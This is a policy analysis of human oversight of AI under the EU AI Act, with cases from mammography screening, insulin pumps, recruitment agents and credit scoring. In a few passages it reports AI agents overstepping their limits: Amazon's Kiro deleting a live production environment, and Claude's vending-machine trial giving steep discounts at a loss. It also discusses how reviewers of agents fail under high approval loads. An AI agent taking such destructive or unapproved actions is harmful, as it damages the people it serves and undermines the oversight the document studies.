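For most women in MASAI's AI group, one radiologist using software read the mammograms instead of two radiologists without it, and the results were at least as good. The trial cannot show how much the radiologist contributed, because no group had its mammograms read by software alone.

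### When German radiologists disagreed with the software

The German study, PRAIM, provides some evidence on this because it recorded what 119 radiologists at 12 sites did with the software's results. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal", a label radiologists could see before they started reading, and used a safety net for the most suspicious ones.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the tagged mammograms and went back to their old software for the difficult ones. One reason was that, for part of the study, the new viewer could not zoom in on all four images at once. The researchers, some of whom work for Vara, the company that makes the software, had to change their statistical method to correct for this. After the correction, they estimated 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and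 5.7 without, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group.

The safety net issued 2,233 alerts after a radiologist had judged a scan "normal". Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases and rejected the alert in the other 1,156, so they were not simply obeying it. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist reading the same scan might have caught some. Finding out how many of the rejected alerts were right will take two to three years of follow-up.

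Radiologists also overruled the "normal" tag. Of the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, they sent 8,032 to a conference, which recalled 1,905 women. Doctors found cancer in 20 of these women and none in the other 1,885.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5%. But a missed cancer can be far worse than a needless recall, which usually means up to two weeks of worry and some tests. A screening programme could reasonably keep a person reading every mammogram for the sake of the 20 women whose cancers would otherwise have been missed, or spend the radiologists' time elsewhere. Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, but it does not settle which choice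 does so.

The tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. In the control group, where they read without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 in the AI group. But they sent almost the same share to a conference in both groups (5.1% and 5.2%). The numbers of cancers are small, and the radiologists' own choices about which viewer to use could explain the difference in detection rates.

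Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" by discouraging needless recalls. Part of the product's benefit could then depend on the same bias that Article 14 is meant to make overseers aware of.

### What happened when the ratings were wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

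| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Weighting the two columns in those proportions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. Copying every rating would have made the inexperienced group more accurate and the very experienced group only about one percentage point less accurate. Because every mammogram came with a rating, the experiment does not show how well the same people would have read the 12 difficult cases, where the rating was wrong, without it.

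A smaller experiment on brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the software wrongly flagged a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, but the pattern fits Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience reduced the bias.

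These experiments are consistent with the trials. MASAI and PRAIM measured outcomes across all the women screened, while Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists respond when the software is wrong. If, among 100,000 women, software helped radiologists find 120 cancers they would have missed and misled them into missing 20 they would have found, a trial would report 100 more cancers detected. An experiment that tested only those 20 cases would show the serious harm to those women but not the larger benefit.

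The working conditions also differed. The German safety net showed its assessment only after the radiologist had given hers, while the radiologists in the experiment saw the AI's suggestion while rating each mammogram. Unlike the experiment, PRAIM also had a second radiologist read each mammogram independently, as a backup if the first was misled. Finally, an error on the BI-RADS scale does not always change what happens to the patient.

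In one respect, the experiment may make people look more vigilant than they are at work. Its readers saw a wrong rating every three or four mammograms, often enough to make an alert person suspicious. In ordinary screening, a radiologist may read for weeks without seeing a serious software error. Reader studies can also contain far more cancer than real screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one woman with cancer for every healthy woman to study the effect of that high rate.

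Agreement between a radiologist and the software can also be misleading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms with AI. When they kept their rating but became more confident in it, this was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Someone checking the records later would see two matching opinions, although the AI's opinion had partly produced the radiologist's confidence.

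A hospital therefore cannot use MASAI's results to show that its own radiologists would notice a mistake. It would have to test the radiologists with planted errors, as Spain's guide recommends, and give the single-reader work to those who do well. Dratsch advises making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society. This could help if radiologists have time to read carefully.

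### Whether radiologists will still be able to read without AI

Experience gave the best protection in both experiments, so it matters whether people lose their skills when they work with AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies performed without AI at Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of these patients after the centres had introduced AI than before.

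The decline is a warning sign, but the study is weak evidence that AI caused it. The study was observational, so the patients, the workload or the way doctors chose when to use AI may have changed at the same time. It also tested doctors only with the software switched off. *Augmentation or erosion?* counts colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps. Doctors could become worse at working without AI while their patients do better overall, as long as the software is available and works.

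The colonoscopy results don't transfer directly to mammography either, because a colonoscopist steers a camera while watching a moving picture, whereas a radiologist studies still images and can return to them. But triage could also weaken radiologists' skills by reducing the number of mammograms they read. If a programme cuts readings by 44% and keeps all its staff, a radiologist who read 10,000 mammograms a year will read about 5,600. The next generation may never gain the experience that protected the best readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months, and Eisemann and colleagues describe their data as coming from a learning phase, so neither study can show what happens after ten years. To find out, a programme could have each radiologist read a sample of mammograms, including past cancers, without AI every year and compare the results over time.

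Loss of skill also affects human oversight under Article 14. A radiologist who can no longer read mammograms well without the software can still legally override it, but she is much less able to tell when she should.

### Two laws for one device

Software that reads mammograms is also a medical device. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act apply together. It is a set of official but not legally binding answers that the Medical Device Coordination Group agreed with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board.

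An AI medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if the MDR requires an outside assessor, called a "notified body", to assess it. The MDR sorts devices into classes by risk and requires this assessment for class IIa and above, but not for most class I devices. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's exemption don't need it either, so a hospital's home-made mammogram reader could fall outside the high-risk rules.

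For a commercial product, the MDR requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as intended, and a design that reduces user error. The AI Act adds further duties, including on training data, logs and human oversight. The manufacturer can cover both laws in one technical file and one assessment. The MDR focuses on the "user", who is the radiologist, while the AI Act focuses on the "deployer", which is usually the hospital or screening programme.

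Two of the group's answers make Article 14 more concrete. One treats human oversight as a way of controlling risk, so the MDR's order of priority applies: first a safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then information for the user. On this reading, a manufacturer that could hide the software's assessment until the radiologist has recorded her own should not rely on a warning in the manual about automation bias. Under the same answer, a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention at critical moments if that would put the patient at risk.

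According to the other answer, the AI Act requires manufacturers to validate human oversight in addition to the clinical evaluation already required by the MDR. Proper validation would mean testing radiologists and software together, as MASAI and PRAIM did. But the group does not specify what such a test must include or what result would be good enough.

This division of work may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Under that proposal, Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly. The Digital Omnibus kept them in Section A, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, but let the Commission limit duties that the MDR already covers. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, responded by focusing on the separate revision of the MDR, where the question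 is still open.

On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that revision by 28 votes to three, with six abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and have the Commission write special rules for AI devices. It also wants rules for health institutions on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states' governments in the Council would follow. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

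For now, Article 14 is due to apply directly to these devices from 2 August 2028. Manufacturers might notice little difference if that changed. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, said in May that a move to Section B would have transferred the AI Act's requirements into the MDR's own safety requirements. Hospitals could be affected more, because their duties to appoint competent overseers and support them come from Article 26 of the AI Act, and the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers. Unless the committee's rules for health institutions replace those duties, the revision could weaken hospitals' duty to give radiologists the time and training to oversee the software, even if manufacturers must still build it so that they can.

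## Insulin pumps and AI agents that act before a person can approve

An insulin pump can't wait for a doctor to approve each dose the way a mammogram can wait for a radiologist, because the patient's blood sugar would often change before the dose was delivered. AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions on someone's behalf, appeal to companies because they work without asking at each step. Both kinds of system would lose most of their value if a person had to approve every action, so oversight has to take another form.

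### A dose every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar from the blood, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Too little can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

An automated insulin delivery system connects a pump to a glucose sensor under the skin, which typically sends a reading every five minutes. Software uses the recent readings and the insulin still active in the body to predict glucose levels. The pump then slightly increases, slightly reduces or stops insulin delivery until the next reading. Most systems still rely on the patient to enter meals, because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it.

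Suppose the glucose sensor reads 6.5 millimoles per litre, a normal value, after falling by 0.5 in each of the last two readings. At that rate, the patient's glucose will reach 3.5 in half an hour, and anything below 3.9 counts as low. The software therefore cuts the insulin now, because the insulin already under her skin will keep working for hours.

Spain's guide to Article 14 treats its hypothetical insulin pump quite differently. In AESIA's example, the system proposes the next dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it using the patient's blood values, and the patient then fills the pump with that dose and administers it. AESIA wants a human in the loop because a wrong dose could immediately endanger the patient's health. AESIA warns that the guide's examples are simplified illustrations, not specifications, and this one resembles a prescription more than continuous automated dosing.

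The same rule would be unworkable for a continuous loop. One adjustment every five minutes makes 288 a day for each patient, or 57,600 for a clinic with 200 patients. Approving them at ten seconds each would take 160 hours a day, which would require twenty doctors working eight-hour shifts without a break. In ten seconds, a doctor could hardly do more than glance at the numbers the software had already used.

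Putting a human in the loop also assumes that it is safe to wait until the person acts. With insulin, a missed dose harms the patient, so the risk to health is a reason against prior approval as well as for it. Doctors can still approve rare decisions, such as a change to the patient's target or maximum dose. AESIA also asks for special attention when a new software version changes the timing of doses, and a doctor could reasonably approve that change too.

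### The patient as overseer

People control real insulin pumps mostly before and after each dose. The clinician and the patient choose a background rate of insulin, and settings or built-in limits cap what the pump may deliver. During use, alarms warn of low glucose, a lost sensor signal or a blocked tube. The patient can pause delivery or switch to manual mode, in which the pump follows the preset background rate. The clinic later reviews weeks of records and adjusts the settings. Under the draft European standard, which has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible, this would count as a mixture of alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review.

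A dose limit and an alarm can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If *L* is the highest rate the pump may deliver, *B* is the rate the patient needs and *t* is the time until somebody deals with a fault, the most extra insulin she can receive is:

(*L* − *B*) × *t*

Suppose an insulin pump user needs 1 unit an hour, her pump's limit is 3 units an hour, and a faulty sensor reads far too high. If an alarm gets her attention after half an hour, she has received at most 1 extra unit. After two hours, she could have received 4. If each unit lowers her glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, she can probably treat the first error with some juice, but the second could lower her glucose by 10, which is more than a normal glucose level. A provider could use a calculation like this to show that its oversight measures are "commensurate" with the risk, but no calculation this simple is available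 for a welfare score.

The person who hears the alarm is usually the patient or, if the patient is a child, a parent. AESIA's example makes doctors the main overseers, though it also recommends training patients and giving them a way to raise alerts. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so Article 26 places no duties on a patient at home. The clinic might count as the deployer, but it is unclear whether it uses the pump "under its authority" while the patient wears it at home. If the clinic is not the deployer, the patient's protection depends mainly on how well the provider has designed the device for someone like her to oversee.

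Patients meet one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight better than almost any professional, since nobody has a stronger wish to avoid a wrong dose. But they can fail another condition, self-control. Low blood sugar clouds thinking and often comes during sleep, so a patient who gets too much insulin may be unable to catch the error. This is a good reason for pumps to cut insulin automatically when glucose falls, and for alarms to reach a relative's phone as well. False alarms are also a risk, because someone woken repeatedly for nothing may silence a real alarm.

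In AESIA's planted-error test for the pump, the system proposes a wrong dose based on abnormal blood values, and a doctor is expected to reject it. A more useful test for a home device would simulate a failed sensor and measure how long the patient takes to notice and switch to manual mode.

### When stopping is dangerous

Article 14 asks for a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Insulin pumps generally deliver only fast-acting insulin, so a patient whose pump stops has no long-acting supply to fall back on. What counts as safe depends on the fault:

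| What has gone wrong | A safe response | The danger of just pressing "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose is already low | Pause insulin briefly and take sugar | If nobody ends the pause, glucose rises too far |
| The sensor gives false readings | Turn off automatic adjustment and keep the preset background rate | The patient still needs insulin |
| The tube is blocked | Inject insulin with a pen and replace the tube | The insulin has already stopped |
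| The pump delivers too much | Disconnect it, treat the low glucose and change to injections | Disconnecting is right, but she soon needs another source |

A pump therefore needs separate controls for stopping the algorithm and stopping the insulin, with labels that a frightened person can understand at night. AESIA recommends that every high-risk system have a means of immediate deactivation, and also mentions a continuity plan for restoring the process. For a pump, the plan may be as simple as carrying an insulin pen, but the stop button is not safe without such a plan. Article 14 also includes the power to "reverse" what a system does, but nobody can take insulin back out of the body. The patient can only counteract a dose with sugar or an emergency drug.

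### Which pumps the Act covers

Article 14 will not apply to every pump. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, not all automated decision-making software is AI under the Act. The software must infer from its input how to generate its output, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. A pump that cuts insulin whenever glucose drops below a fixed number would probably not count as AI, but software that has learned to predict glucose from patients' data probably would. Many controllers are harder to classify because they combine equations that engineers wrote with values that adapt to the patient.

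EU device law puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, so an insulin pump that uses AI should need an outside assessment, which is a condition for high-risk status under the AI Act.

The European Commission also interprets "safety component" to include any component whose failure would endanger someone, even one that exists only for convenience or efficiency. One of its examples is software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed. The Commission counts loss of function and timing errors as failures. By the same reasoning, an AI feature that saves a pump's battery would be a safety component if a fault in it could cut off the insulin.

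The AI Act's definition of AI draws a line that makes little sense from the patient's point of view. A pump can deliver the same wrong dose at the same speed whether it uses a fixed rule or a learned model. Device law covers both, but Article 14 would cover only the learned model.

### Agents that sift job applications

Agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system more easily. The Act never mentions them, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that they satisfy every element of the definition. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses other software to carry them out and adjusts its plan to the results. A recruitment agent might screen CVs, rank applicants, book interviews and draft rejection emails. It is high-risk because selecting job applicants is an Annex III use, whereas an agent that writes code is usually not high-risk. An employer that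 builds its own CV-sifting agent may also take on a provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

Under the European Commission's draft, a company could not avoid these duties by dividing the work among several agents, each with a harmless task. The draft treats systems that together materially influence a decision about a person as a single system, expressly including agents that coordinate through linked actions. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the outputs that influence the decision. For example, software that only schedules interviews can be exempt, but presumably not if it passes information to the agent that ranks the applicants.

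This approach suits oversight as well as classification, because the harm may come from the combination of systems, but the draft covers only classification. The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements. Until those guidelines appear, providers have to work out how one person can oversee a linked system as a whole.

Many providers will also lack information about the models their agents use. An employer's agent usually runs on another company's general-purpose model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act does not make model companies disclose enough about their models' behaviour for the agent's provider to build effective oversight.

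### Why approving every step fails

Suppose a company receives 400 applications and its agent takes 12 actions on each, such as opening the CV, checking a qualification and updating a database. A recruiter who approved every action would make 4,800 decisions, which would take her 20 hours at 15 seconds each. In that time, she could spend three minutes reading each application herself.

A person asked to approve every action would also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* compares a safeguard that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer with five requests reads each one carefully. The reviewer with five hundred is primed by the three-hundredth routine request to keep clicking "approve", so a harmful action late in the stream gets through. The paper concludes that oversight is safest when only some actions are sent for review.

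Finding that number means weighing two effects, since a longer list includes more of the harmful actions but leaves less attention for each. The table uses invented figures for an agent that takes 500 actions a day:

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Share of harmful actions on her list | Share of those she catches | Share of all harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 that look riskiest | 70% | 90% | 63% |
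| The 100 that look riskiest | 90% | 75% | 67.5% |
| All 500 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Sending her every action would work better than sending her 100 only if she still caught more than 67.5% of the harmful ones. Which is better also depends on how well the software recognises risky actions, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* stresses that people disagree about what is risky. An employer would have to measure, in its own office, what share of harmful actions she catches and what share of risky actions the software recognises.

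Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a reviewer with 4,800 requests cannot. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents (2026)* therefore concedes too much when it argues that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

A reviewer who checks every step would still miss violations that no single step reveals. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines a company where one agent may read confidential papers about a deal and another may send messages to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and a breach occurs only if information from the papers reaches the traders. Something similar could happen in recruitment. A scheduling agent needs to know that an applicant has asked for a sign-language interpreter, and a ranking agent needs to read the applicant's file. If the request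 ends up in the file and lowers the applicant's rank, a recruiter who approved each step separately will have unknowingly approved discrimination.

Small errors can also add up. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found products that the staff wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and the business lost money. A manager approving the discounts one at a time might have found each reasonable. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s, so a good trial in one workplace is weak evidence of how a system will perform in another.

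### How often users approve and interrupt

The available figures on how people supervise agents come mainly from programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company sees this as a sign that review can become a habit, but accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell careful users from careless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, users who approved 97% would reject 300, which could include all the harmful ones or none.

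Anthropic has made "auto mode", which lets Claude Code work for longer without interruption, the default on several of its plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If that also holds for other kinds of work, a human check on each step may add delay without improving safety. Business users who adopted the mode also submitted about 25% more code changes, but this only measures output, and keen users may have adopted it first.

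An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), drew on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Users also interrupted the agent more often over the same span, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%.

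Experienced users thus seem to move from being in the loop to being on it. They may interrupt more because they watch more closely, or only because, with approvals turned off, they can no longer refuse a bad step before it happens. Neither figure shows how many errors people missed. Programmers can also spot errors more easily than recruiters, because faulty code often fails when they run it, whereas a recruiter may never learn that the agent rejected the best applicant.

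### Where to put the human decision

Nannini and colleagues would reserve prior approval for irreversible actions where the remaining risk would be unacceptable, because reviewing these afterwards is not enough. They read Article 14 as requiring only oversight powers that are "appropriate and proportionate", not approval before every action. Their examples of irreversible actions include emailing third parties, moving money and changing live databases. While the agent waits for confirmation, it should carry on with any work that does not depend on the answer. For example, a recruitment agent could hold back one rejection email while it reads the next CV. This approach is more permissive than AESIA's usual advice that a person validate each action of a high-risk system.

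Some mistakes happen so quickly that only prior approval or a restriction on what the agent can do would prevent them. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and triggered a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Pressing "stop" after the deletion would not have restored the environment.

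In recruitment, the irreversible step is harder to identify. Sending a rejection email is an obvious one, but if the agent ranks 400 people and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the other 380 people have in practice lost their chance before any email goes out, even though the software could still move them up the list. The rule has to depend on what happens to the applicant, not on whether the software can reverse its ranking. At a minimum, the recruiter could read a random sample of the 380 applications and all those just below the cut-off. Nannini and colleagues make a similar suggestion for credit scores close to the decision threshold.

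Under a simple test from Spain's data protection authority, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people unless a human oversees it. A recruitment agent can easily combine all three, since strangers write the CVs, some CVs mention health or religion, and the agent's ranking affects the applicants.

Employers can also set limits in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes rules that apply to everything an agent has done so far as well as its next action. When a rule requires approval, the software pauses the agent and shows the reviewer the relevant part of its history. An employer could, for instance, bar an agent that has seen interpreter requests from ranking applicants, or require a person to open an applicant's file before a rejection goes out.

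But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this problem about emergency shutdowns, which need a trigger specified in advance. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may do damage that matches no trigger. Rolling the system back requires a safe earlier state, and irreversible actions may leave none.

Good logs would at least help a reviewer find violations afterwards. An ordinary log lists what the agent did, when, and whether it had permission. Janssen argues that such a log cannot establish whether a person could have intervened, because it does not record who had the authority to stop the action or how much time they had. In the recruitment example, the log would also have to label the interpreter request as protected information and record whether it reached the ranking agent. Janssen claims only that these details are necessary, since a log that contains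 them can still be false or incomplete and cannot show what happens inside the model. Janssen has designed an experiment in which panels of experts would judge the same cases from three kinds of log, but has not reported results.

### Safe limits for doses and for decisions

The pump and the recruitment agent both act without waiting, but the people overseeing them have very different things to work with:

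| | Insulin pump | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep one number within a range | Compare people for a job, using many tools |
| Limits in advance | A maximum dose | Bans on certain data or actions, but no number that marks a fair ranking |
| Signs of error | Often visible in later readings or symptoms | Often none, because rejected applicants disappear |
| Safe stop | Preset background rate or injections | Keep all applications open and send nothing more |
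| Overseer | Usually the patient, who suffers from a mistake | A recruiter, who usually does not |

The pump's advantage is incomplete because the sensor that should reveal an error may have caused it. Even so, its designers can state in numbers what it must never do, and doctors can check those numbers against the patient's needs. An employer can only partly imitate this by giving the agent a narrower job. For example, the agent could extract qualifications from CVs and point out missing documents, while people decide whom to reject. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can impose costs that undermine the main reason for using an agent, and a company that wanted to automate the whole process would probably agree.

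If the company does want the agent to rank people, nobody can set a limit equivalent to an insulin pump's maximum dose. The closest substitute is for a recruiter to read each application before the company rejects it. At three minutes each, 400 applications take 20 hours, as long as approving all 4,800 actions, but the recruiter spends that time on the decisions that matter to the applicants.

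## Credit scoring and hiring

A recruiter can read 400 applications in half a working week, but a large lender may receive 50,000 in a day. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 4,170 hours, which is a full day's work for some 520 people without breaks. Few lenders that buy scoring software would also hire that many people to check it.

Wrongful refusals are also hard to detect. A lender finds out when someone it approved does not repay, but it will probably never learn that someone it refused would have repaid. Employers have the same problem with the applicants they reject. A breast-screening programme, by contrast, can count many of the cancers it missed, because they turn up later. A lender could get comparable figures only by approving some people it would normally refuse and waiting to see who repays, which costs money.

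### Reading some files or watching the totals

Overseers in such a business can read a selection of files or look for patterns across all of them. If the lender employs 50 reviewers, they can read 4,800 applications a day, just under a tenth of the total. What they find depends on which applications they receive.

Reviewing only the applications that score close to the cut-off may miss the worst mistakes in the data. These applications are the obvious candidates for human review because a small correction changes the result. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, also concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases. But if a credit file contains a stranger's unpaid debts, the applicant may score so far below the cut-off that no reviewer opens the file.

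A random selection would include some of those people. If 1% of the lender's decisions are wrong, 500 applicants a day get the wrong answer, and 4,800 random files would contain about 48 of them. If the reviewers recognised the errors, the lender would learn roughly how often its system fails, but the other 452 or so applicants would get no help.

The lender could also review the files of people who object. They often know things the lender does not, such as that a debt on their record is not theirs. But many people never object, and an applicant who does not know why the lender refused her cannot tell whether she has grounds to object.

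Some mistakes are easier to see in the totals than in individual files. Say a software update makes the system too suspicious of irregular income, and the approval rate for self-employed applicants drops from 60% to 54%. A reviewer reading single files would see slightly more refusals than usual, each of them plausible. But if 5,000 self-employed people apply every day, chance alone would rarely move their daily approval rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Someone watching the totals would notice the drop on the first day, after about 300 extra refusals.

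The same person would never notice the man with the stranger's debts, who is one applicant in 50,000. She would also miss a bias present since the system's launch if she only compares this month with last month. Comparing groups could reveal it, but only for groups the lender records, and many lenders do not know their applicants' ethnicity.

She also needs a measure of fairness. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticised the 2021 proposal for lacking any measurable standard, and the final Act does not supply one either. Two common measures can easily conflict. "Demographic parity" requires the same approval rate for each group, while "equalised opportunity" requires the same approval rate among the people in each group who would repay. If 70% of one group and 60% of another would repay, a system that approved exactly those people would satisfy equalised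 opportunity but violate demographic parity. A lender also cannot fully measure equalised opportunity, because it does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight products that let people without much technical training build predictive models. Very few had a display that compared results between groups, and most gave users no meaningful way to adjust or override decisions about fairness. A small employer that builds its own screening model with a product that lacks such a display might therefore have nobody monitoring results by group.

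The two methods work best together. When the approval rate for self-employed applicants drops, the lender can send 500 of their files to reviewers, who can find out whether the system or the economy has changed. This combination still falls well short of AESIA's advice in the Spanish guide to keep a human in the loop even when there are many decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act probably allows it, since oversight only has to be proportionate and effective, but data protection law is a separate obstacle.

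### When the score is already the decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete some that she considered wrong. According to the judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

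That reply mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, and if the bank made the decision, SCHUFA had not made one. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be the automated decision.

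On 7 December 2023 the Court answered that it can, if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The judges went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- **It must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, so this was not in dispute.
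- **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to, but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

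Producing such a score is therefore forbidden in principle. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In each case, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023).

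After this ruling, a credit agency cannot escape Article 22 just because a bank clerk formally takes the final step. It is less clear how the test applies when the clerk properly reviews the application. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. At one, staff read every file and usually reach the same conclusion as the score, while at the other they accept the score without reading the file. Both banks might seem to draw strongly on the score, but only the second lacks real oversight. A bank could show that its staff exercise real oversight by hiding the score in a sample of files and checking whether they still reach similar decisions.

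Intervening is also difficult in this case. An employee at the agency can correct the data and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, while an employee at the bank can grant the loan but does not know how the score was calculated. On Sterz and colleagues' account, effective oversight requires the same person to have both epistemic access, which the agency's employee has, and causal power, which the bank's employee has. The two companies could partly fix this by letting the bank's reviewer report a wrongly recorded debt and get a new score before she decides.

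The case concerned only credit, but the Court's reasoning could extend to a company that scores job applicants for employers, if those employers rarely consider applicants with low scores.

In 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 through a second "Digital Omnibus", separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. By March 2026 a draft circulating among member states' governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Unless the final law restores it, lenders will still have to follow the wording that the Court interpreted.

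### What the applicant may ask, and what the reviewer must do

The Court returned to credit scores on 27 February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula does not meet this requirement. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the answer contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

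Telling an applicant what would have changed the decision lets her help oversee her own case. If the lender says it would have approved her without the unpaid bill from 2023, she can reply that she never had such a bill, which no reviewer could have known from the file. But she sees only her own result, so she cannot tell whether the system disadvantages self-employed people in general. Somebody still has to monitor results across all applicants to find that out.

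Two European authorities have tried to describe what a reviewer must do for her involvement to count. The Dutch data protection authority wrote in its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention that the reviewer must contribute to the decision and not be there only as a symbol. The guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. A manager at the lender might then ask whether reviewers know where the score tends to go wrong, whether the screen shows them the score before the file, whether they can spend fifteen minutes on a hard case, and who checks how often they disagree.

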